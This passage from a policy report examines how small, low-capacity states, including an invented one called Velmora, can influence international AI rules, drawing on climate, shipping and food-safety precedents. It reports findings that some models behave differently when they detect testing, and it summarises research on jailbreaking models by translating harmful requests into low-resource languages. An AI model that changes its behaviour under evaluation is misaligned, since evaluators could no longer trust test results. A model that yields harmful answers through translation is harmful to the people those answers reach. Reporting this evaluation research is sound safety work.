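It also left the cotton producers without a deal and led the United States to put more effort into bilateral trade agreements, where a small country negotiates alone. Within weeks, under American pressure, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru, several of which wanted such agreements, left a separate coalition on farm trade. Gathii's *The High Stakes of WTO Reform* reviews a book that blames the WTO's deadlocks on its secretive procedures. More open procedures might have exposed the disagreement sooner, but they couldn't have resolved it, because some countries demanded all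 four subjects and others refused to accept any.

### Baku, 2024

The 2024 climate conference in Baku had to set a new target for finance to developing countries, which wanted $1.3 trillion a year. On 22 November a draft from the hosts offered $250 billion a year by 2035. By the next day rich countries were ready to accept $300 billion.

AOSIS, the alliance of island states, wanted a guaranteed minimum of $39 billion a year, and the LDC group wanted $220 billion. Together, these minimums made up most of the money on offer, so other developing countries had reason to resist them. On the afternoon of 23 November, negotiators from both groups walked out of a closed meeting, saying that nobody had consulted them properly. They made clear that they still wanted a deal, and they returned within hours.

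Early on 24 November the conference adopted the $300 billion figure, without the minimums. It also promised efforts to triple payments from the main UN climate funds by 2030. The walkout may have helped to get some of the wording that favoured the poorest countries, but the $300 billion figure was circulating before it.

The two groups had less bargaining power than the governments at Cancún because they wanted something from the other side. If the Baku talks had collapsed, the rich countries would have kept their money. Donald Trump had also just won the American election, so waiting a year would probably have brought a worse offer. Refusing to agree can block an unwanted rule, but it rarely secures a benefit. Velmora's request for warnings is closer to what the two groups wanted at Baku, so walking out would be a poor way to pursue it.

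### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can vote when consensus fails. Before its meeting in April 2025, Pacific island states had helped gather more than 60 governments in support of a levy on every tonne of greenhouse gas from ships. The levy's supporters probably had enough votes to win, according to an analysis cited by Gabbatiss (2025) in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*. But most governments wanted broader agreement, and the chair's draft replaced the levy with fees on emissions above certain limits.

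This was a large concession, because the Pacific states had wanted at least $150 a tonne. According to a campaigners' statement published by Sea and Job, a ship using ordinary fuel in 2028 would pay $380 a tonne on 4% of its emissions and $100 on another 13%. That averages about $28 a tonne across all its emissions, less than a fifth of the islands' figure. Saudi Arabia called for a vote, and the compromise, known as the Net-Zero Framework, passed by 63 to 16. Nine Pacific states and Seychelles abstained, registering their protest without risking the result. Tuvalu complained that the negotiations had excluded Pacific voices.

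The framework still needed formal adoption in October. A week before the final vote, three American cabinet members published a list of possible penalties for the framework's supporters, including visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. "Our fellow IMO members should be on notice," they wrote, as quoted by the Jamaica Observer (2025).

In *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, Friedman, Bearak and Smialek report nine diplomats' accounts of what happened in private. An Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors would not be able to go ashore in American ports. Two people, neither of them the negotiator himself, said a Jamaican negotiator had been told he could never visit the United States again. The State Department called the accusations of intimidation false, while the administration stood by the penalties it had published. Larger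 states also came under pressure. In *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues (2025) report that eight European envoys, officials and observers gave similar accounts of personal threats.

On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and under the IMO's rules a procedural motion comes first, as Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* explains. Only the 108 parties to the relevant part of the pollution treaty could have voted on adoption, but Mongabay's *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance* (2025) notes that another 27 delegations could vote on adjourning.

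The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. It would have failed if four of its supporters had switched sides, or if eight of the 29 governments that abstained or were absent had voted against it. A small state's vote seldom matters that much, and the American officials evidently knew it. But defeating the motion would not have guaranteed the framework's adoption. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* puts the opposition close to the one-third that could have blocked it.

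Threats don't explain every vote for delay. Dominica's ambassador feared higher import prices, and he and Papua New Guinea's delegate wanted to know how governments would divide the fee revenue, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. Some oil states reportedly also offered incentives. Researchers at University College London, quoted in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, consider American and Saudi pressure central but find the full shift since April hard to explain.

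In 2026 the framework at first seemed to recover. Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* reports that after the spring session, observers thought slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted it. Schuler reports for the shipping site gCaptain that it came through the September talks largely intact. The IMO had set aside 4 December to resume the adjourned session. But a working group in November ended without an agreed text, and the regular committee met that day instead and did not vote on the framework, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

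The committee agreed instead on an outline for a replacement. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the replacement would merge the two sets of emissions targets for now and let companies invest in green projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund. Ships would have to comply from 2030, and talks on the new text start in April 2027. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would have made later work on the rules harder. He has a point, since states that lose a close vote may not enforce the result, but the delay also rewarded the governments that had made the threats.

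Small states changed their votes between meetings. The table combines the sources above with S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) and Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*.

| Meeting | Result | Island states | States with large ship registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Framework approved, 63 to 16 | Nine Pacific states and Seychelles abstained; Singapore voted for it | Panama voted for it |
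| October 2025 | Delay approved, 57 to 49 | Some Pacific states that had abstained now supported the framework; Pacific delegates walked out in protest | Panama voted for delay; the Bahamas, Liberia and Malta voted for it or abstained |
| December 2026 | No vote; new outline agreed | Small islands generally backed the framework; Tonga attached a statement of concern to the new outline | Liberia and Panama had backed a rival proposal in the spring |

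The last column shows an unusual kind of power, which comes from ship registers. Many shipowners register their vessels in countries such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, and the IMO's rules give weight to registered tonnage. According to the *MEPC ES 2 Meeting Summary* from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's register, an amendment under the usual procedure takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object. A poor country with a big register can therefore have more influence over the rules than a rich country without one. It also has more to lose, because higher American port fees on ships flying its flag would drive shipowners to another register.

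The Pacific states gave up the levy in exchange for the framework, but the framework then became the most ambitious option in the next negotiation. Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe now talks of "taking the fight elsewhere", perhaps to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). If Velmora has to accept its fallback of notice within seven days, it should consent only on condition of adoption at the same meeting. Otherwise opponents may accept the concession and then ask for another.

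### What low-capacity states can withhold on AI

A single vote at the UN currently gives a small state little bargaining power over AI rules. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, so no small state's vote could have changed the result. Withholding consensus in the UN Global Dialogue gives a state no more power, because the Dialogue doesn't negotiate a text. Votes and consensus would both matter more if the Assembly began work on a binding agreement. The shipping case suggests that pressure would then grow too, because the American campaign concerned a rule that would cost companies money, whereas the UN's existing AI resolutions cost them nothing.

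A signature is more useful, but only for a short time. The sponsor of a declaration wants signatories from every region at the launch, and the first poor country to sign matters more to the sponsor than the twentieth. Velmora should therefore ask for the phrase it wants before it signs.

Minerals look like low-capacity states' strongest source of leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo mined about three-quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled within the year. South Africa produces most of the world's platinum and ruthenium, both used in hard drives. In September 2026 Congo's prime minister linked cobalt to AI infrastructure. Jahangir and Hendrix report that South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, went further, saying Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" and tying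 this to its minerals and to processing more of them at home.

Neither government offered to trade its minerals for a particular safety rule, and both have better uses for that leverage. Most cobalt goes into batteries, and many batteries are now made without it. A cut in supply would hurt carmakers and Congo's own budget before it hurt an AI developer, and Chinese companies control much of the mining and refining. Congo could probably use its leverage to get a processing plant or a better price for its cobalt. If it bargained for incident warnings instead, it would give up those gains for something that benefits every other country as well. Most low-capacity states have no such mineral to bargain with.

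Local-language data has some value to a developer that wants to sell in the country, though less if few people speak the language. Data centre sites matter more where a country has spare electricity and cooling water, but the developer can usually build in a neighbouring country instead. Once the developer has built in the country, the government may be reluctant to upset its largest electricity customer. The government could more easily trade either asset for a narrow contractual promise, such as direct notice of incidents, than for a clause in a treaty.

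Velmora's market of two million people is too small to influence a developer. Twenty-one states of that size would together have 42 million people, somewhat more than Poland. Their governments could agree to buy only from developers that promise to warn them, which would require a shared purchasing clause rather than a treaty. The clause would work best for health, tax and other public systems, where the government is the customer, and worst for chatbots that people use on their phones.

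### Weighing a clause against a reprisal

The cabinet can estimate roughly whether a fight is worth having by comparing the expected gain with the expected cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 72-hour clause is worth $20 million to Velmora over ten years, mostly in shorter payment failures, and that a reprisal, such as a cancelled aid project, would cost $10 million. The expected gain is $20 million multiplied by the chance that Velmora's action decides the result. The expected cost is $10 million multiplied by the chance of a reprisal.

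| What Velmora does | Chance it decides | Expected gain | Chance of reprisal | Expected cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the clause alone | 1% | $0.2 million | 10% | $1 million | −$0.8 million |
| Blocks consensus alone to get the clause | 15% | $3 million | 40% | $4 million | −$1 million |
| Votes as one of twenty-one | 30% | $6 million | 3% | $0.3 million | +$5.7 million |

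If Velmora blocks alone, it is more likely to get the clause, but it becomes conspicuous, and the others may drop the whole agreement instead of giving in. Blocking as part of a group of twenty-one makes Velmora less conspicuous and the others less likely to drop the agreement.

The last row may understate the chance of reprisal. The American energy secretary said he personally spoke to officials in about 20 countries before the shipping vote, so twenty-one governments could all be threatened. If each faced a 10% chance of reprisal, the balance would still be $5 million in Velmora's favour.

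Holding the group together is harder. If Velmora alone drops out, the group's chance of deciding the result might fall only from 30% to 29%. Velmora would lose $0.2 million in expected gain but avoid $0.3 million in expected punishment, so it would come out slightly ahead. At the higher risk of reprisal, leaving would be worth $0.8 million. Every other member has the same incentive, and an opponent doesn't have to win over all twenty-one, since four would have been enough in the shipping vote.

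The members therefore need a reason to stay that doesn't depend on the vote. They could stop sharing meeting notes and staff with a government that defects. They could also agree to compensate a member that is punished for its vote. Covering a $10 million loss would cost each of the other twenty $500,000. Some couldn't afford that, but even a partial promise would make a threat less frightening. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* proposes that donors make aid and trade preferences binding so that nobody can use them as bargaining chips. That would help more, but donors would have to give up a tool they find useful.

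The calculation also treats a government as one person, but the threat may be aimed at the delegate's own visa or family. Velmora's cabinet should send its voting instructions in writing and share them with the rest of the group. A delegate under pressure can then truthfully say that the cabinet decides the vote, and changing it will require calling the capital and getting several ministers to agree.

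## Taking part in scientific panels, technical standards and model tests

Suppose the twenty-one states win their clause, and developers must report any "serious" AI incident within 72 hours. The negotiators will probably let a technical committee define "serious". Evaluators at a few institutes will decide whether a model that misbehaves only in Velmoran has failed a test. A delegate who questions either decision will hear that experts have already settled it.

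Diplomats have good reason to rely on experts, since few diplomats could design a test for a language model, and a treaty that fixed the method would probably be out of date before it entered into force. Low-capacity states find it hard to take part in this work because it needs specialists, their scarcest resource. But the experts have too little evidence from countries like Velmora, and supplying some can cost less than sending a delegation.

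### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to review existing research, report once a year and issue shorter briefs in between. Its 40 members serve for three years and represent only themselves. The Secretary-General recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

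The Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the UN Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The list still passed by 117 votes to 2. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not vote on who would assess the science for the next three years. Some may have wanted to avoid taking sides, and others may have had no delegate available.

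The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists eight members from Africa, one each from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. They make up a fifth of the panel, close to Africa's share of the world's population but below its share of UN member states. Four of the eight are from least developed countries. Cabo Verde, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Singapore, which belong to the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), have members on the panel, but no Pacific island does.

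Panel members don't always work in their home countries. Senegal's Adji Bousso Dieng is at Princeton, Nigeria's Rita Orji is at a Canadian university, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis is at an American one. They may know their home countries' problems very well, but a ministry in Dakar can't assume that its own researchers have a colleague on the panel. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, used to negotiate on AI for the developing countries' bloc.

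Oweke describes a dispute over how much governments should be involved in the panel. Developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is better protected from powerful governments, but weak governments also have no formal way to correct its drafts.

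The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. It found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Some models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems don't yet exist. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

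On inequality, the panel argued that a country can gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel's example was an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which is close to what Velmora's cabinet fears. The panel has Ethiopian and Ugandan members, but the report doesn't attribute the example to anyone, so it isn't proof of their influence.

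Aneja and Gupta criticize the report, as they do the Global Dialogue, for seldom making clear who is responsible for harm. The criticism is partly fair. The panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, but it didn't ask which firm should answer for which harm.

The report also repeats the 2024 figure of 118 countries left out of AI governance, which was already out of date. The figure is still used because it is simple, published and easy to quote, and a small state that wants to be cited could publish figures like it.

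Velmora has little chance of a seat on the panel before February 2029, when the current terms end, but it could get evidence into the panel's reports much sooner. The panel synthesises existing research and acknowledges that most of it comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Unlike a confidential ministry memo, a published study by Velmora's university would help fill that gap.

Jahangir and Hendrix reported in September that Barbados would host the panel's second in-person meeting in November 2026, the month of the Bridgetown summit. Hosting lets local researchers meet the people who write the text, but it gives the government no say over it. On 22 November the panel issued a brief on building AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel argued that countries can adapt open models cheaply with rented computing power and carefully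 chosen local data. It found that investment in data is the most reusable kind of investment and also the scarcest. allAfrica's account of the brief mentions weaker safety in languages including African ones and Caribbean creoles. The meeting's location or the panel's member from Saint Kitts and Nevis might explain the mention of creoles, but no public record shows that either did.

### What wider authorship changed in climate science

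The UN climate panel, the IPCC, has been trying to recruit authors from poorer countries for decades. Developing countries and former communist economies supplied 37% of the experts for its 2013–14 assessment. Their share rose to 44% of those selected in 2018 for the next assessment, and to 51% of those selected in 2025 for the current one. On the AI panel, 19 of the 40 members (48%) come from China or the Group of 77, so it started with roughly the share that the climate panel took 37 years to reach. But both panels' figures include experts from large countries such as China, India and Brazil, which have many scientists to nominate.

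Researchers have mostly counted the authors, and showing what the newcomers changed is much harder. In *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report* (2016), Corbera and colleagues traced where the people who wrote the 2014 volume on cutting emissions had trained and with whom they published. American and British institutions dominated the training, and a small number of authors regularly wrote together. Corbera and colleagues concluded that recruiting from more countries might widen the range of views less than people had assumed. Their evidence concerns careers and networks, so it doesn't show whether a particular author changed a particular paragraph.

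The influence of developing countries is easier to see in a 1995 dispute at the IPCC. Some of the economists whose work it was assessing had valued a life lost in a rich country at about fifteen times one lost in a poor country, because they based the values on what people could pay to avoid a risk. India and other developing countries objected, and a small London campaign group, the Global Commons Institute, helped organise the protest. The chapter's authors kept their text, but governments changed the summary that most officials would read. It stated that there was "no consensus about how to value statistical lives".

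The objectors didn't need to have written the chapter to succeed, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The UN's AI panel has no such step, so if its economists put a very low value on a payment failure in a poor country, Velmora could complain only after publication. But line-by-line approval is slow, and governments that dislike the science can use it too. Oweke notes that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and a panel that reports on AI every year could hardly accommodate the same delays.

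Governments can also influence which questions scientists study, as they did with the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. A government could ask the AI panel for a brief on cross-border incidents, but the panel could refuse.

### How a technical standard gets written

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, writes standards on subjects such as risk management and how an organisation should run its AI systems. Its members are national standards bodies, which in many countries are separate from the ministry that handles AI. Voting members, officially called participating members, must vote on drafts and contribute to the work. Observing members receive the documents and may comment.

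A voting member normally runs a mirror committee at home, where companies, academics and officials agree on the country's comments and choose experts to send. Most newcomers should start there. In a country with few AI companies, however, the local offices of foreign suppliers may hold most of the seats, and the national comments may resemble those the suppliers submit in other countries.

A standard usually takes about three years and goes through these stages.

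| Stage | What happens | What a small state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the voting members that vote must agree, and in a committee of this size at least five must promise an expert | Find four partners that will each supply an expert |
| Working draft | Experts write the text and settle disputes by discussion | Send the same engineer every time |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments on each clause | Offer replacement wording |
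| Enquiry | National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment | Vote against, with technical reasons |
| Publication | Companies buy the standard and begin to apply it | Decide whether national law or contracts should cite it |

At the enquiry stage, a draft passes if two-thirds of the voting members that take part support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If forty bodies vote, eleven objections with technical reasons are enough to stop it. In theory, half of Velmora's coalition could block a bad definition of a serious incident, but each would need the right to vote and somebody able to write the reasons.

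In the mid-2020s the committee had about forty voting members and a couple of dozen observers. Only a few African standards bodies have held voting seats, including those of Kenya and of Uganda, which is a least developed country. The membership changes often, so a ministry that needs the current number can count it from ISO's public page for the committee. Counting seats can overstate participation, because a standards body can vote on every draft without sending an expert to a working group. The count also shows which countries were absent but not whether their absence affected the standards. To find an effect, someone would have to compare successive drafts with the comments on them and identify a requirement that changed, and those documents are not generally public.

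Time is a bigger barrier to joining than money. ISO sets its membership fees largely by the size of a country's economy, and full members don't pay extra to sit on a committee. Some national bodies, including those in the United States and Germany, charge organisations for a place in the mirror committee. A single published standard costs around 200 Swiss francs, which matters more to a university in a poor country than to a software company. If Velmora's engineer spends ten days a year in meetings and half a day a week on drafts, the work takes about 35 days a year, and the engineer's comments probably won't have much influence for the first year.

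European bodies are also writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the standards the EU accepts will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Velmora can't vote on these standards, but the European committees adopt some ISO and IEC texts, so wording it secures in SC 42 may later appear in European requirements.

### What a travel fund achieved in food safety

The Codex Alimentarius Commission provides the best test of whether paying for countries to attend gives them influence. Two UN agencies, the FAO and the WHO, set it up in 1963 to write food standards, and nearly every state belongs to it. Its standards are voluntary, but since 1995 World Trade Organization rules have treated them as the benchmark for food safety measures. A country whose groundnuts exceed a Codex limit for mould toxins may lose its export market, so poor countries gained a reason to attend.

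Many countries couldn't afford to send delegates to Codex meetings, so in the early 2000s the FAO and WHO started a trust fund to pay for officials' travel. Over about twelve years it brought in delegates from well over a hundred countries. Reviewers found that it widened attendance much more than it improved what the new delegates contributed, and some countries stopped attending after their support ended. In 2016 the two agencies redesigned the fund to give governments multi-year grants for building national Codex committees, which do the same job as a mirror committee.

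Attendance alone can matter when members vote. In July 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The United States and Brazil wanted the limits, while the EU and China opposed them. Almost any small delegation could claim to have decided the outcome. But the vote doesn't show that any of them had its own position, and either side could easily have recruited a delegate whose travel was funded but who had no instructions.

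Some low-capacity states influenced the content of Codex standards more clearly by supplying data. Sorghum is a staple across the Sahel and much of East Africa but a minor food in Europe, and for years Codex had little information on the toxins that mould produces in it. The trust fund managed an EU-funded project in which Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan collected and tested samples. In the same years, Nigeria and Sudan led the drafting of an annex on sorghum for the Codex code on keeping these toxins out of cereals, and the commission adopted it in the mid-2010s.

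A rich country seems unlikely to have led that work. The sampling and the work on the annex overlapped, so the text can't be attributed entirely to the new data. But the states involved brought knowledge of a crop that the other delegations had little reason to study. AI evaluators similarly have little reason to study most African languages.

### Kenya in the safety institutes' network

Ten governments' testing bodies work together in a network formed in 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego,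 with Britain as coordinator.

Kenya is the only African member of the AI safety network. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Singapore is the only small island state in the network, and no least developed country is a member. The network has no open application process like the UN panel's, so a new country has to persuade the existing members to invite it.

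The network's texts are not binding, but they can have wide influence. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, covering how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the guidance builds on an American publication. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France published papers alongside it. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision that a test will inform. This is good advice for Velmora, though it comes from a country with far more staff. Kenya published none of the three papers, but it may have shaped the joint guidance in discussions, which leave no public record.

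A joint safety test in ten languages is better documented. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the network's 2026 report on the test, has chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu; the tenth language was English. The evaluators gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Another AI model scored the answers, and people checked the scores.

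*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Singapore led the exercise and the analysis, ran both models on its own platform, and wrote the guide for the human checkers. The participating institutes discussed the categories of harm, but Singapore built the tools that applied them. Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the chapter on them. It didn't choose the models or define the measures, and the records don't show that it had a right to repeat the evaluation.

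Kenya could probably afford its share of the work. If the prompts were divided evenly among nine translated languages, each language had about 670, and two models would have given about 1,300 answers. At three minutes an answer, one person could check them in about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. Translation, a second checker and the writing would add several more weeks, but the work would still cost far less than a testing institute.

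The Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models, and the models sometimes gave part of a harmful answer along with a disclaimer. The 31-point figure doesn't measure a gap between Kiswahili and English, but a Kenyan ministry choosing between two products would still want to know that they behave so differently in the language its citizens use.

This is the clearest traceable effect that a low-capacity state has had on the content of AI testing. The report includes an analysis of Kiswahili by named Kenyan staff, who could do the work because Kenya had joined the network. But Kenya added findings to a list of harms that others had organised, and there is no record that it added a harm to the list or got a developer to fix a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration". That is a little harsh, since Kenya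 gained authorship and experience and, because both models are open, could rerun the tests if it found the computers.

The record doesn't establish why the exercise omitted Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. Neither Ethiopia nor Nigeria is in the network, but Iran and India aren't members either, and the exercise covered Farsi and Telugu. Another institute can evidently supply a language if it has staff who speak it.

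The network has also run a joint exercise on AI agents, in which Kenya took part. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. Again, no public evidence shows that Kenya put fraud by AI agents on the programme, though it is an obvious concern for a country that relies on mobile money.

### Do English safety results hold in other languages?

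*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested OpenAI's then leading model on 520 harmful requests, in English and in translation. The model complied with under 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% in at least one of a small set of less-resourced languages. The gap would be smaller for a single language, but the result was still alarming for countries whose languages had played little part in safety training.

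*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of whether such a gap persists. The researchers tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful behaviours from a standard benchmark, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One AI system translated the prompts and another judged the answers. The researchers found that a gap remained after further years of multilingual safety training.

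The reported results exclude 25 of the 100 behaviours, the ones about copyright. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. It looked safer in Yoruba only because it was less able. The same could happen with more dangerous requests, and a low rate of unsafe answers in a small language might rise as models become more fluent in it. Evaluators need to measure whether a model can do the task in the language before they attribute safe answers to its safeguards.

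With 75 behaviours left, the results are also imprecise. If 20% of the answers in one language were unsafe, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, so a modest difference between two languages could be due to chance. The automatic judge is another source of uncertainty, since Meta didn't list Swahili or Yoruba among the judge's supported languages. It may miss a harmful Yoruba answer or mark a clumsy translation as dangerous. The network had an advantage here because it used human checkers.

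All three open models in these tests date from 2024 and are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results can't establish how the newer models behave in Swahili. The panel's general finding about less-resourced languages makes further testing worthwhile, but a regulator shouldn't assume that percentages from the older models apply to new products.

The small test took about two hours on a consumer computer, and its designers chose tools that would let a student repeat it. Velmora's university could start with the same method, using people to translate the prompts if no translation system covers Velmoran. Two native speakers could check 75 prompts and the answers from two models within a week. The university should publish the rates but share the details of any weakness only with the developers, so that the report doesn't help people misuse the models.

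That study could then go to the UN panel, to the engineer on the standards committee and to Kenya, which might raise it in the network. It would also give Velmora's delegate something specific to bring to the next UN Dialogue. Iluobe and Selvan found that African strategies pay little attention to the risks of frontier systems, so an official from the region may have few instructions on the subject, and a local result is a practical place to begin. To test closed frontier models, which it can't download, the university would still need the free access that the cabinet listed as its fallback.

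## Carrying out and enforcing the rules at home

A warning about an AI incident helps the invented state of Velmora only if somebody there reads it and can act on it. Velmora has no developers to supervise, so most of its enforcement work concerns the companies and public bodies that use foreign models. Its cabinet might create a five-person office for this work, with a head, two engineers, a lawyer and an investigator.

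### What five people can do

| Task | What it takes | Can the office do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point for incidents | Someone who answers at any hour and knows who uses which model | Yes, if it shares a night rota |
| Powers over deployers (the organisations that use AI) | A law that lets officials demand records and order a system off | Yes, for a dozen large ones |
| Purchasing rules | Standard clauses in public contracts | Yes |
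| Data-centre oversight | A register of large sites and their main customers | The register, but not checks on what the computers do |
| Making a foreign company answer | A local representative, or help from the company's home government | Seldom alone |

The contact point is harder to staff than it looks. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even before holidays, so the office should share the computer emergency team's rota. Somebody should also test the contact point. UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) describes an exercise in which researchers posed as traders and sent a standard question to 124 official enquiry points. Only 39% answered, and the problem affected countries at every level of development.

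Velmora can enforce rules on deployers such as banks and mobile-money companies because they have premises, money and licences in the country. The central bank already inspects these firms and could add a few questions about AI. Purchasing rules are even easier to enforce, because the finance ministry can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks its contract. A register of data centres would also cost little, since the electricity company knows which customers draw several megawatts. But five people could not find out whether someone inside one of those data centres is running a dangerous model.

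The foreign developer is the hardest to deal with. Velmora can require the company to appoint a local representative before it sells to the government, but a company that sells only through a website can ignore a fine from a Velmoran court.

### Adopting a rule without applying it

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, rich governments and the IMF promoted twelve sets of financial standards, on subjects such as bank supervision and accounting. Western officials had dominated the drafting, but most East Asian governments promised to adopt the standards. Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, examined whether they kept that promise.

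He identifies four points at which a standard can fail. Parliament may refuse to pass it. The government may choose not to enforce it once it has passed, which he calls regulatory forbearance. The civil service may be too weak, too corrupt or too independent to apply it. Finally, companies may disobey it. He argues that paper compliance is most likely when a rule costs companies a lot and outsiders can't easily check whether they follow it. The costs fall on a few firms straight away, while the benefits come later and are spread across everyone, so the firms lobby harder than the beneficiaries.

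Walter tested this by comparing two standards. An IMF standard on publishing economic data was cheap to meet, and anyone could look up who had met it. International accounting rules were expensive for companies and hard for outsiders to check. By the end of 2003, eight of the ten major East Asian economies met the data standard, but none had fully adopted the accounting rules, though some had adopted parts.

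A rule on bank capital was more widely adopted on paper. In a World Bank survey, 90% of countries reported adopting the international minimum capital ratio of 8%. Official figures for early 2002 put the average ratio at Indonesia's main banks at 19.3%, yet the rating agency Moody's gave the country's banks an E, its lowest grade for financial strength. The rating covers more than capital, so both could be accurate, but the gap is a good reason to examine the banks' accounts.

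In his later book *Governing Finance*, Walter found varying degrees of "mock" compliance in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. South Korea had a large and skilled civil service, so a shortage of officials can't be the whole explanation.

His argument suggests that governments would adopt AI duties only on paper when those duties are expensive to carry out and hard for outsiders to check. An example is testing every model in the local language before a hospital uses it. A foreign inspector who doesn't speak the language would struggle to tell a real test from a form filled in without one. By the same argument, governments would be more likely to follow through on naming a contact point, which costs little and which anyone can check with an email.

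### The grey list

Money-laundering rules show what happens when outsiders do check compliance and can penalize countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, writes these rules. It has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations, so most had little part in drafting them.

FATF assessors give each country two sets of marks, for its laws and for how well they work. In 2022 the organisation reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still had trouble using them. A country with serious gaps goes on a public list, usually called the grey list, until it completes an agreed plan. Foreign banks then become more cautious about dealing with it. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces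 capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

The FATF listed Barbados, Jamaica, Mauritius and Uganda in February 2020. Mauritius, which has a large offshore finance industry, got off the list in October 2021. Barbados and Uganda stayed on it until February 2024, and Jamaica until June 2024. The penalty probably worked fastest where the government had both skilled regulators and an industry to protect.

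An experiment in *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) gives stronger evidence that pressure can change behaviour. The researchers posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, to see which would ask for proof of identity, as the FATF's rules require. Firms in tax havens asked far more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which had helped to write the rules. Governments had threatened the havens for years, but nobody was in a position to threaten the United States.

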